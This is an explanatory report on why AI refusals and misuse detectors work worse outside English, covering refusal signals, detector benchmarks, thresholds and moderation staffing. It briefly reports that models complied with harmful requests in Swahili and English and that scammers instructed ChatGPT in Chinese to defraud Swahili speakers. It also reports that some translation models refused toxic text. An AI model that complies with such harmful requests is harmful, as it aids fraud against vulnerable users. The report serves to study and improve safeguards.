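These percentages measure how strongly harmful prompts register along the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English, not how often a model refuses. A figure of 1% for Hausa means that harmful Hausa prompts barely register along that direction. The model might still refuse them through some other mechanism, or it might produce nonsense that helps nobody. In Amharic, for instance, the models often repeated the prompt or garbled the script.

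Oppong and colleagues therefore ran a separate check that is closer to how the models behave. They calculated how likely each model was to produce a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the local language. The average was about 1%. The check counts only these standard phrases, so it misses refusals that are worded differently or given in French.

The two measures also rank Hausa and Swahili differently. Averaged across the models, a standard refusal was more likely in Hausa (3.57%) than in Swahili (0.22%), even though Llama's internal signal was weaker in Hausa. The internal measure may help explain why a model fails to refuse, but it cannot replace reading the replies.

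Native speakers who read some of the responses judged Llama's refusals comparatively better in Swahili, which fits its stronger signal there. They also found that Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, so misunderstanding cannot explain every failure. The African-focused model AfriqueQwen sometimes answered harmful requests even in English.

The study tested only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had not specifically trained them to be safe in African languages. Larger models may do better. The results matter most when people download a small model and run it themselves, because no provider's detector is there to catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

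Developers can improve refusals without collecting huge datasets in every language. Lemofouet and colleagues review work by Paul and colleagues (2025), who found that 40,000 carefully filtered examples trained a Hindi model at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Liang and colleagues (2026) made models safer in low-resource languages by editing a small share of their parameters, with almost no loss of reasoning ability. But other work in the review found that training a safe model on a new language can weaken its refusals, even when all the training text is harmless. A team that improves a model's Hausa should therefore retest the model's refusals.

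### What frontier developers test

A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The list leaves out Spanish, Bengali, Swahili and Hausa.

The right language to test is the one the scammer uses to instruct the model, which is not always the victim's. The Cambodian scammers who wrote to people in Swahili and Kinyarwanda gave ChatGPT their instructions in Chinese, so a model that refused reliably in Chinese could have protected speakers of both languages. If a scammer gives instructions in Swahili, the model would need to refuse reliably in Swahili.

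When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without extra instructions, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests. The figure was 99.53% on the company's own website, where the model receives standing instructions about safety. Both tests left out the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production, including its probes, so they measure only the model's refusals.

The scores combine all seven languages, so they can't show whether a model did poorly in one of them. With the same number of prompts in each language, a model that scored 99% in six and 69% in the seventh would have a combined score of about 94.7%. Nothing suggests that this happened with Fable 5.1. Anthropic traced most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against the earlier Claude Opus 5 to requests about illegal drugs.

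A multilingual test may also measure something other than safety. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content according to a policy its user supplies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* includes results in 14 languages, but they come from a test of general knowledge, and OpenAI says they do not directly assess how well the model classifies content.

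The largest testing gaps concern the most dangerous uses of AI. Tests for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026). The paper was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers. Even for other harms, most multilingual benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

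Anthropic released upgraded versions of its two models in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the version open to everyone has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Because a user's protection in those two fields depends on more than refusals, testing only the model's refusals in another language would miss part of the system. The Forum considers it unclear whether the weaker safety some researchers have found outside English comes from models, the classifiers around them, or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately because each kind of failure needs a different fix.

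Counting refusals is also a poor measure of danger in these fields. The danger depends on how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which varies with where the person is and what they can read. Someone searching the web in Swahili may find less technical material than someone searching in English, so the same answer could help them more. An answer that seems low-risk in one country could be a serious help in another where access to biological materials is poorly controlled. The Forum therefore calls for baselines in each language that show what people can find without the model.

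Such tests are hard to create. The questions can contain dangerous information, so sending them to an ordinary translation service could leak it, and export controls may limit who can read them. The Forum also wants the people who design and grade the tests to be both experts in weapons or cyberattacks and native speakers of the language. A biology test in Hausa would need virologists who are native Hausa speakers and have permission to see the questions.

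## Why do misuse detectors misread some languages?

A detector learns to recognise harm from labelled examples, most of which are in English or Chinese or are derived from English originals. Providers do not publish how well their private detectors work in each language, so the best evidence comes from open-weight detectors and public moderation services from companies such as OpenAI and Google. These tools classify single requests and replies, so they cannot detect a fraud spread over many accounts, but they are trained in much the same way as providers' private text classifiers.

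### Few examples, and most of them translated

Qwen3Guard is a family of open-weight detectors from Alibaba's Qwen team. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it supports 119 languages and dialects. Its 1.19 million training examples are 27% Chinese and 22% English, and 11 other languages make up most of the rest. The remaining languages together account for less than 6%, or about 67,000 examples.

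A detector can apply some of what it learns in one language to similar languages. *CREST* (2025) relied on this when it sorted 100 languages into groups and trained its detector on only 13 of those languages. But *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that a detector that scores well in English can still do much worse in other languages if it wasn't trained to distinguish harmful from harmless text in them.

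Developers usually fill the gap with machine translation. PolyGuard, an open-weight detector for 17 languages, was trained on 1.91 million examples, 1.47 million of them machine-translated from a single English dataset. Each translation kept the label of its English original (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *PolyGuard*). People who checked 50 examples per language gave the translations an average of 81 out of 100, and they nearly always judged the translated text the same way as the English.

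The translations mostly kept the original meaning, but they can only contain kinds of harm already in the English data. A detector trained on them could recognise a Thai version of an American scam but miss a scam that depends on a Thai payment app.

### Dialects and scripts

Detectors also misread varieties of English, so more data would not solve the whole problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research from 2019 in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The models had learned this from human labels. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive.

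Detectors can also miss misuse because of the script it is written in. Many people write Hindi online in Latin letters, so a list of Hindi slurs that contains only words in Devanagari, the language's usual script, will miss slurs written that way. People also mix languages within a sentence, and Sabadin and colleagues note that most safety tests include no mixed-language text, so detectors' error rates on it are largely unknown.

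### Local references

In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) had native speakers write or check prompts about life in seven Southeast Asian countries, each in a local language and in English. They then scored how well detectors, moderation services and general-purpose models separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, with 100 as a perfect score.

Scores averaged about 6 points lower in the local languages than in English. They were about 36 points lower for requests involving local taboos than for general topics, even when the requests were in English. A detector can therefore process the language of a request correctly and still miss that the request is harmful in Myanmar.

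Some of the 36 points may come from the scoring. The measure tends to fall when fewer of the cases are harmful, and the taboo prompts included many borderline ones, which counted as harmless. Local people did not always agree about these cases either. Some Thai annotators considered criticism of the royal family safe and others considered it unsafe. (Insulting the royal family has legal consequences in Thailand, but criticising it is not illegal.)

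Prompting a model to consider local norms helped only if it had already learned them. In the local languages, the instruction raised the score of SEA-LION, a model trained on a lot of Southeast Asian text, by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5.

### One alarm threshold for every language

Most detectors give each text a score, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. If the detector tends to give lower scores in Swahili than in English, a threshold that works in English will be too high for Swahili.

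Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this on a harmless task in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. They asked three commercial services to work out what users wanted from the same 1,000 requests in 51 languages. For the request "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's service gave the right answer a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. It chose correctly in all three languages, but with a threshold of 0.9 it would have acted only on the English version.

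OpenAI's service cleared the threshold for 59% of all requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. In that study a person would handle the rest, but a misuse detector that raises an alarm only above its threshold would let them through.

A shared threshold can also produce opposite errors in two well-resourced languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested a classifier whose typical score for harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the threshold set at 0.5 for both languages, it missed 54% of hateful sentences in French and 25% in Portuguese, but it flagged 42% of harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese.

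Setting a separate threshold for each language only partly solves the problem. Yao and colleagues chose thresholds that aimed for a 5% error rate among automatic decisions in every language. The services still handled 17 to 19 percentage points more requests in English than in the average other language, because they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones outside English.

Choosing a threshold also takes labelled data. With 83 examples per language, the researchers could almost never show with 90% confidence that a threshold met the 5% limit. With 300, they succeeded in more than half of their attempts on two of the services. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that thresholds checked only in English gave much less reliable decisions in lower-resource languages, with no sign that anything was wrong, so a company that skips this work may not notice the problem.

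### Five detectors against native speakers

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on hate speech in 11 languages: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, PolyGuard, and two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

The harmful sentences expressed hatred without slurs or swearing. The harmless ones looked like hate speech, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. A system that relied on individual words would do badly on both. Native speakers wrote or checked the sentences, and the researchers compared each system with individual native speakers who labelled the same sentences.

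The table gives some of the results. A system's score is the chance that it ranks a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system would score 1. The native speakers' score is the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones, which is comparable to a system's score.

| Language | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
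|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mandarin | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Across 11 languages, the five systems did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of 55 system-language pairs. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

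PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones. In English it flagged 61% of the harmless sentences and missed less than 1% of the hateful ones. Changing the threshold for Arabic would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Counting only false alarms can make a detector seem to work well in a language it handles badly. The word list flagged no harmless sentences in Hindi, but it also missed every hateful one, because it matched nothing written in Latin letters.

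The gap between languages grew as the systems improved. The large Qwen3Guard is 13 times the size of the small one, but it scored only 0.04 higher in Arabic and no higher in Hindi, while the average for the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The difference between the best and worst languages rose from 0.20 to 0.29, and for PolyGuard it was 0.33. The gap grew partly because the small model scored poorly in every language, which left little room for a difference.

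The study covered hate speech but not fraud, hacking or weapons, and it didn't test any provider's private detector. It also used Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard outside their intended purpose, which is to judge requests to a chatbot. On a different set of safety tests in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the large Qwen3Guard did about as well in Arabic as in English, so its weakness in Arabic may be limited to subtle cases like those in the study.

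Two of the three authors co-founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third advises it. They argue that detectors should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, and Tuteliq works on detectors of that kind. However, they tested none of its products, and others can check their numbers because the test sentences and code are public.

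### What the errors do to a review queue

Seemingly modest differences in error rates can have a large effect when people have to read the alerts. In this invented example, two languages each have a million conversations, including 100 harmful ones. The reviewers for each language can read 1,000 alerts, which they pick at random.

| Step | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
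| Harmful conversations flagged | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 100 × 0.6 = 60 |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 | 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 |
| Total alerts | 1,090 | 5,060 |
| Share of alerts that reviewers read | 1,000 ÷ 1,090 ≈ 92% | 1,000 ÷ 5,060 ≈ 20% |
| Harmful conversations found | 90 × 0.92 ≈ 83 | 60 × 0.20 ≈ 12 |

Reviewers find about 83 harmful conversations in language A and 12 in language B, although both groups do the same amount of work. False alarms cause most of this gap. If the detector's recall in language B rose to 90% and nothing else changed, reviewers would find about 18. If its false positive rate fell to 0.1% instead, they would find about 57.

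Hiring more reviewers would also help, but only to a limited extent. A team that read all 5,060 alerts in language B would find 60 harmful conversations, which is fewer than it would find by reading 1,000 alerts in language A. It would miss the other 40 harmful conversations in language B because the detector never flagged them.

### Translating first

A provider could translate every conversation into English and use its English detector. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, tested this on toxic comments. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best off-the-shelf classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. But translating first did better than a classifier trained on the same kind of text in only three of the seven languages where one was available.

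Translation helped most in languages that already had a lot of digital text, so it could widen the gap between them and other languages. Some translators were general-purpose language models, which sometimes refused to translate toxic text. A version trained specifically for translation refused far less often.

Newer results are more encouraging. When Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to translate the requests in their study, the share that OpenAI's service handled automatically rose from 36% to 58% in Swahili and from 27% to 57% in Javanese, close to the 59% in English. Khmer, Cambodia's main language, reached only 45%. When the researchers again aimed for a 5% error rate in every language, English kept a lead of 7 to 14 percentage points.

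The requests in that test were originally in English, which might make them unusually easy to translate back. The researchers also tested requests that native speakers had written in five African languages, including Hausa and Swahili, and translation helped with those too. All of these requests were short, ordinary ones to a digital assistant. A scammer's slang would be harder to translate, and even a good translation of a local reference doesn't help if the detector cannot recognize what it refers to.

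### Better multilingual detectors

Detectors trained for many languages are improving quickly. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), released in November, had an F1 score of 83.1 out of 100 on PolyGuard's own test of chatbot replies in 17 languages, compared with about 74 for PolyGuard. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. HaloGuard 2.0 is also smaller, with 0.8 billion parameters to PolyGuard's 7 billion.

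An F1 score depends on how much of the text is harmful, so a good score on a test can mean little in a review queue. About 17% of the replies in PolyGuard's test were unsafe. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 360 of them and wrongly flagged 1,482 safe ones, giving a recall of about 93% and a false positive rate of about 6%. At those rates, 1,000 alerts from the invented example would contain only one or two harmful conversations. Everyday traffic is probably easier to judge than test cases, so the real false positive rate might be much lower, but a provider can't tell how much lower from the F1 score. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason.

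A detector's score also depends on which test its developers choose. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that the large Qwen3Guard, in its more permissive setting, scored 0.84 out of 1 on PolyGuard's translated prompts but only 0.52 on real toxic prompts in several languages. The SingGuard detector scored 0.89 on the real prompts. The two sets of prompts also differ in subject, so translation may not explain the whole drop.

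A detector designed for one region can work almost as well in local languages as in English. For *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had language models write training examples about Southeast Asian food, festivals, politics and other topics, about 870,000 for each language. The largest SEA-Guard model scored 99.0 in the local languages and 99.5 in English on prompts that native speakers had written about their own countries. OpenAI's moderation service scored 86.4 and 95.3. On harder prompts about local taboos, SEA-Guard did slightly better in the local languages than in English, but scored only about 62.

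Native speakers still need to check synthetic examples. Thirty-two people reviewed 100 examples each and judged 8% to be poor in both writing and labelling. Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched to Thai or English. The team left out Khmer and Lao because it had no benchmarks in those languages.

Regional detectors can also perform unevenly across languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a detector for Indian languages that outperformed an earlier multilingual detector in every language tested. The new detector's F1 score for judging replies ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 across languages missing from its training data.

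### A stronger model as the reader

Large general-purpose models often handle languages other than English better than small detectors do. On general topics in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, GPT-4o scored 92.3 in the local languages and 94.9 in English, a gap of 2.6 points, compared with 9.7 points for OpenAI's moderation service. A newer frontier model might do better still, although automatic judges disagree with human annotators more in some languages than in others.

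A provider could limit the cost by showing such a model only the conversations that a cheaper detector has flagged. In the invented example, if the stronger model removed 90% of the false alarms in language B and kept every correct alert, reviewers would have 560 alerts. They could read them all and would find 60 harmful conversations instead of 12. The other 40 harmful conversations would never reach the stronger model because the cheaper detector had scored them too low.

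### Are stronger models closing the gap?

GPT-4o and SEA-Guard both perform almost as well in the main languages of Southeast Asia as they do in English, and translation now removes much of the gap in many other languages. Detectors therefore probably don't always have to be much worse outside English.

But progress is uneven. The larger Qwen3Guard still lagged in Arabic and romanised Hindi, and the OpenAI service was much less confident in Javanese even though it runs on a GPT-6 model from autumn 2026. HaloGuard 2.0 has a higher average across 17 languages, but that does not show that the weakest ones caught up. The gap is probably closing for languages with plenty of data or a dedicated regional project, and much more slowly for the others. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is closing in providers' private detectors.

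### Tests written by native speakers

Better tests would show which languages a detector needs work in, though they would not repair it. Tests with too few cases can mislead. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages in which a detector had the same 10% error rate. With 100 test cases per language, the best and worst languages still appeared to differ by about 9 percentage points on average, by chance alone. A tester would need about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of noticing that one language's error rate was really 10 points higher, and about 800 to notice a 5-point difference.

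Measuring a low false positive rate takes many more than 200 harmless test cases. In the invented example, most of the difference between the two languages came from a false positive rate of 0.5% instead of 0.1%. In 200 harmless cases, a detector would raise an average of one false alarm at the higher rate and 0.2 at the lower, which is too few to reliably tell the two rates apart. Even a detector that raised no false alarms in 3,000 harmless conversations could have a true false positive rate of about 0.1%.

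Harmless conversations are plentiful, but it is harder to find people to write and judge harmful ones. *SEA-SafeguardBench* paid 50 annotators 18 dollars an hour but found nobody who met its requirements for Cambodia, Laos, Brunei or East Timor. Public tests by native speakers also mostly cover hate speech. For scams, coercion and child grooming, Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset in any language that pairs harmful messages with harmless ones that look the same.

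## Why do companies and governments build this capacity in so few places?

Hiring reviewers and commissioning test cases in Khmer or Hausa costs money, and providers mostly decide whether to spend it. They may think a language has too few users to justify the cost, or all their staff and contacts may be in places where it isn't spoken. Regulators and journalists may press them harder in some countries than in others, and their home governments may care more about some threats than others. AI companies publish too little to test these explanations directly. Social media companies have faced the same choice for longer, and EU law makes them publish some relevant figures.

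### When a language pays for itself

Suppose covering a language costs a company $2 million a year for reviewers, test data and local experts, and is worth $0.50 per user a year because it keeps customers and prevents scandals. The company breaks even at 4 million users. With 10 million users it comes out $3 million ahead, and with 1 million it loses $1.5 million.

Now suppose that covering the smaller language would also prevent $3 million of harm, mostly to fraud victims who are not the company's customers. The total benefit is $3.5 million and the cost is $2 million, so the coverage is worth having. But the company receives only $500,000 of the benefit, so it has no financial reason to provide the coverage.

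A subsidy of a little over $1.5 million a year would make it worthwhile to cover the language. So would a 20% chance each year of a $10 million fine for not covering it, since that costs $2 million a year on average. If better translation and detectors cut the cost of coverage to $400,000, a million users would be enough to justify covering it.

The value of each user matters as much as the number of users. If advertisers or subscribers in a poorer country bring in so little that coverage is worth only $0.05 per user, the company needs 40 million users there to break even. De Gregorio and Stremlau make a similar argument in *Inequalities and Content Moderation* about African markets that social media companies see as marginal to their profits.

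Moderation also costs more in some languages than in others. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. They then simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets and people review those at the top. About 1,000 moderators could have prevented most of the exposure to hate speech in German, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many because of differences in the number of tweets and how well the classifiers worked. A weak classifier therefore makes a language more expensive to cover, which gives a company another reason not to cover it.

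### Reviewers per language

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. The table uses figures for the first half of 2025 from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The last column shows how many orders to act against illegal content Facebook received from national authorities.

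| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users in the main countries | Reviewers per million users | Official orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 37.1 million | 17.1 | 744 |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 9.4 | 242 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 5.5 | 27 |
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 24.3 | 0 |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 5.0 | 457 |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 2.7 | 0 |

The ratios are rough because the reviewers also work on Instagram and the user numbers cover only Facebook. Meta has about 4,600 additional reviewers worldwide for content that can be reviewed without language skills, such as nudity.

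The smallest languages get very few reviewers. Estonian has three, Maltese has one and Irish has none. But the number of users does not explain the whole table. Polish has more than ten times as many users as Croatian but less than a quarter as many reviewers per user. Meta does not explain this difference. Croatian reviewers can probably read Serbian and Bosnian too, which may make them more useful to the company.

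More reviewers do not guarantee better decisions. Users or Meta later reversed 18.5% of the automatic removals in German, compared with 6.4% in Estonian and 6.3% in Irish. The software might be more accurate in Estonian and Irish, but perhaps fewer people appeal in those languages, or nobody who could recognise a mistake reads the appeals.

X's team covered a much narrower range of languages. An older edition of X's *DSA Transparency Report* lists 1,275 moderators, 1,117 of whom had English as their primary working language. There were 69 for German, 67 for French, 15 for Spanish, five for Portuguese and one for Italian, although some of the others could work in a second language. X said it hired for the languages most common in the reports its moderators reviewed. This method can perpetuate gaps in coverage. If people who report posts in Latvian never get a useful answer, they may stop reporting,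 and X will then see little need for Latvian moderators.

Some widely spoken languages have too few moderators. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used the EU reports to compare moderator numbers with the amount of content in each language. Relative to content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic received on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on Twitter/X. These languages have hundreds of millions of speakers, so a platform can spread the fixed cost of covering them across many users. Lower revenue per user or weaker pressure on the companies could still explain the shortage.

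### Languages outside the EU's rules

Most platforms report moderator numbers only for EU languages, according to The Media Leader. Swahili, Tamil and Hausa are therefore missing from most of this evidence, and Spanish and Portuguese appear only because they are also EU languages.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American digital rights organisation, spent 18 months studying moderation in four languages that the EU's rules leave out: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed moderators, company representatives, language activists and others. For the Tamil study, it surveyed 147 users in India and Sri Lanka and held 17 interviews. One of the main findings was about how Tamil speakers get around moderation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation*.

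*Think Outside the Data* (2025) covers the same four languages through interviews with 22 AI experts, some of whom worked for local start-ups or firms that build moderation tools. Drawing partly on the Kiswahili study, it reports that harmful posts in languages of the Global South often stay up, while badly designed systems also remove harmless ones. It blames companies for concentrating their resources on English speakers in the West, even though users in the Global South are the largest and fastest-growing group.

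These interviews are good evidence of what users and moderators experience, but weaker evidence of why companies set their budgets as they do, because the researchers could not see the companies' accounts. They also show a problem with the official counts. Maghrebi Arabic is a group of dialects, so readers could not tell from a figure for "Arabic" moderators whether any of them understood Moroccan or Algerian posts.

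### What pressure achieves

In 2021 The New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, that 87% of the company's budget for classifying misinformation went to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world. North Americans made up about 10% of its daily users. Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries.

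Fixed costs alone do not easily explain the split in Facebook's budget, since one English-speaking team could serve many countries. American users were worth more to advertisers, but American politicians and journalists were also watching Facebook closely, so the budget does not show how much of the spending was due to profit and how much to outside pressure.

In *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, Nicholas and Bhatia describe how Meta, Google and others responded to years of complaints about their neglect of regions outside the United States and Europe. The companies introduced language models that they said could detect harmful content in dozens of languages. Such a model is much cheaper than a team of reviewers for each language, but it may handle even officially supported languages poorly, as the Arabic and Hindi results for Qwen3Guard show.

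Official pressure can be measured a little better, and it does not appear to determine staffing. Lithuania sent Facebook more orders than any EU country except Germany, and about nine times as many as Germany relative to its users. Yet there were only five Lithuanian-language reviewers per million users, compared with 24 for Croatian, even though Croatia sent no orders. Orders are only one form of pressure, though, and a few hundred add little work for a company that removed almost 24 million ordinary posts and comments in the EU in the same six months.

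Fines might matter more. Germany's hate-speech law allowed fines of up to €50 million when Tonneau and colleagues collected their tweets. They estimated that preventing 80% of the exposure to hate speech in German would have cost Twitter about $21 million a year. Doing the same in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's revenue. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. If these estimates are about right, Twitter could have afforded much better moderation in both languages, and a company that expected to pay the maximum fine would have saved money by improving its moderation.

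In the simulation, Twitter had enough moderators to reduce exposure meaningfully in only three languages, German, English and French. Its staffing left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. However, when Tonneau and colleagues checked the actual hateful tweets, about 80% were still online after five months, with no detectable difference between languages. The samples were too small to reveal anything but a large difference. Even so, the German law may have brought in moderators without getting much more hate speech removed.

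Companies have cut staff even though they must publish staffing numbers. TikTok reported 6,354 human moderators for the EU in October 2024 but 3,738 in its update for the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. Software now makes 94.1% of TikTok's removals without human review.

Companies can also describe their coverage in ways that hide gaps. In 2024 TikTok said it had language capabilities in at least one official language of every EU country, but Kroet (2024) reported that the company had no dedicated moderators for Maltese or Irish. Both could be true, because English is an official language of Malta and Ireland.

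The published numbers need checking. The EU introduced a standard format for transparency reports covering the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight large platforms and found problems with the data from every one. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people.

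### What AI companies disclose

There are no equivalent figures for AI misuse, even imperfect ones. Anthropic describes its safeguards staff by profession, such as data science or threat intelligence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to publish how many people investigate misuse, which languages they read or where they work. Anthropic lists the languages in which it tests refusals, but does not say who could investigate a case in any of them.

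Reports required by EU law may soon provide a little more information. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so the Digital Services Act's strictest rules will apply to it from January 2027. Very large services must report on the qualifications and linguistic expertise of their moderation teams within six months of designation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. OpenAI's first report is therefore due by the end of February 2027.

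That report may still leave out most of the information relevant to misuse detection. The Commission based its decision on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says it is unclear how far the rules will apply to ordinary conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI might count the people who handle complaints about search results but not those who investigate fraud, and it would only have to list official EU languages. The decision does not apply to Claude.

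Other governments could ask for similar information about their own languages. Meta already publishes details of the staff who moderate content for Türkiye in a separate report. But a government that wants these details may also want posts removed for political reasons, so companies have some reason to be cautious about which demands they meet.

### Staff and partners

The importance of location is especially hard to judge because AI companies do not say where their investigators work. The threat reports contain only hints, such as the fact that three of the African cases relied on outside tips.

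A company can hire people with the language skills it needs even if they work far away. Meta hires other firms to supply reviewers around the world, and its teams work in more than 80 languages. An AI provider could do the same and would probably need far fewer people, because it investigates selected accounts and does not have to judge every public post.

Local contacts are harder to acquire than language skills. A reviewer in another country can translate a message in Hausa, but may not know which Nigerian bank would confirm a fraud or which journalist has been following the gang behind it. The location of review teams therefore probably explains the lack of local partners better than the lack of reviewers.

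Potential partners may also lack money of their own. In Kenya, for example, most funding for AI research comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). A Kenyan group that wanted to investigate AI misuse might have to seek funding from the companies it was watching.

### Which governments can test AI?

Governments have built some capacity of their own through AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems. An international network of these institutes and similar government offices has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network started in November 2024, has since dropped "safety" from its name, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom coordinates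 it.

The AI safety network has no members in Latin America and only one in Africa, Kenya. India and China have created comparable bodies but do not belong to the network. Kenya's special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented the country at the network's launch in San Francisco, according to the Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Kenya has a national AI strategy that runs to 2030 but no dedicated AI law, and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019.

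Membership lets Kenya take part in joint work such as the ten-language test, which included Kiswahili. That test used open-weight models, so participants did not need a provider's permission. The American and British institutes have also tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Kenya is not known to have an arrangement to do so.

Neither kind of testing reveals who is misusing a model. The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document's methods for evaluating models, which cover how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep good records. The description mentions no arrangement for members to see providers' records of misuse. If a fraud ring in Nairobi used ChatGPT, Kenya's membership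 in the network would not by itself help the police find out.

Governments outside the network could learn from its published methods, but most lack the staff to apply them. Resources are a concern even within the network. France's institute published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access and expertise, recommending that they start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something.

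### The priorities of home governments

A provider's home government can influence which threats the provider looks for, through laws, contracts and shared intelligence. The published cases fit this idea, since most with a known origin came from China, Russia or Iran, which the United States treats as adversaries.

American AI policy has a similar focus. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that aims to secure computer chip supplies and counter Chinese AI efforts, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel were already members.

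But this evidence shows only that companies and the American government worry about the same countries. Both could be responding to the same real operations. The companies also look beyond American adversaries, and have published cases from France, the Philippines, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which all have friendly relations with the United States. To show that government priorities had changed what a company could detect, someone would need to know how the company divided its investigators between countries before and after a change in policy.

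The explanation is more convincing for public institutes, because governments decide what they study. A British institute has good reason to examine attacks on British banks, and its work may protect people elsewhere if it leads a company to fix a model. But the institute has less reason to pay a Hausa speaker to study romance fraud in Nigeria.

### The New Delhi commitments

At the same summit in India, on 19 February 2026, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made together with Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket. In the first, the companies agree to help produce evidence about how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. In the second, they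 recognise the need to make models better in more languages and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures.

The commitment on usage could help outsiders estimate rates of misuse, because companies hold the user numbers required for those estimates. But its stated purpose is to inform policy on work and the economy.

The clearest public follow-up on languages is the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 paper on weapons and cyberattack tests, which cites the commitments. It suggests sorting languages into tiers, because no company can test all of them in depth. High-priority languages would get full testing, a further group would get basic testing, and low-resource languages would get a minimum level of safety and some research funding.

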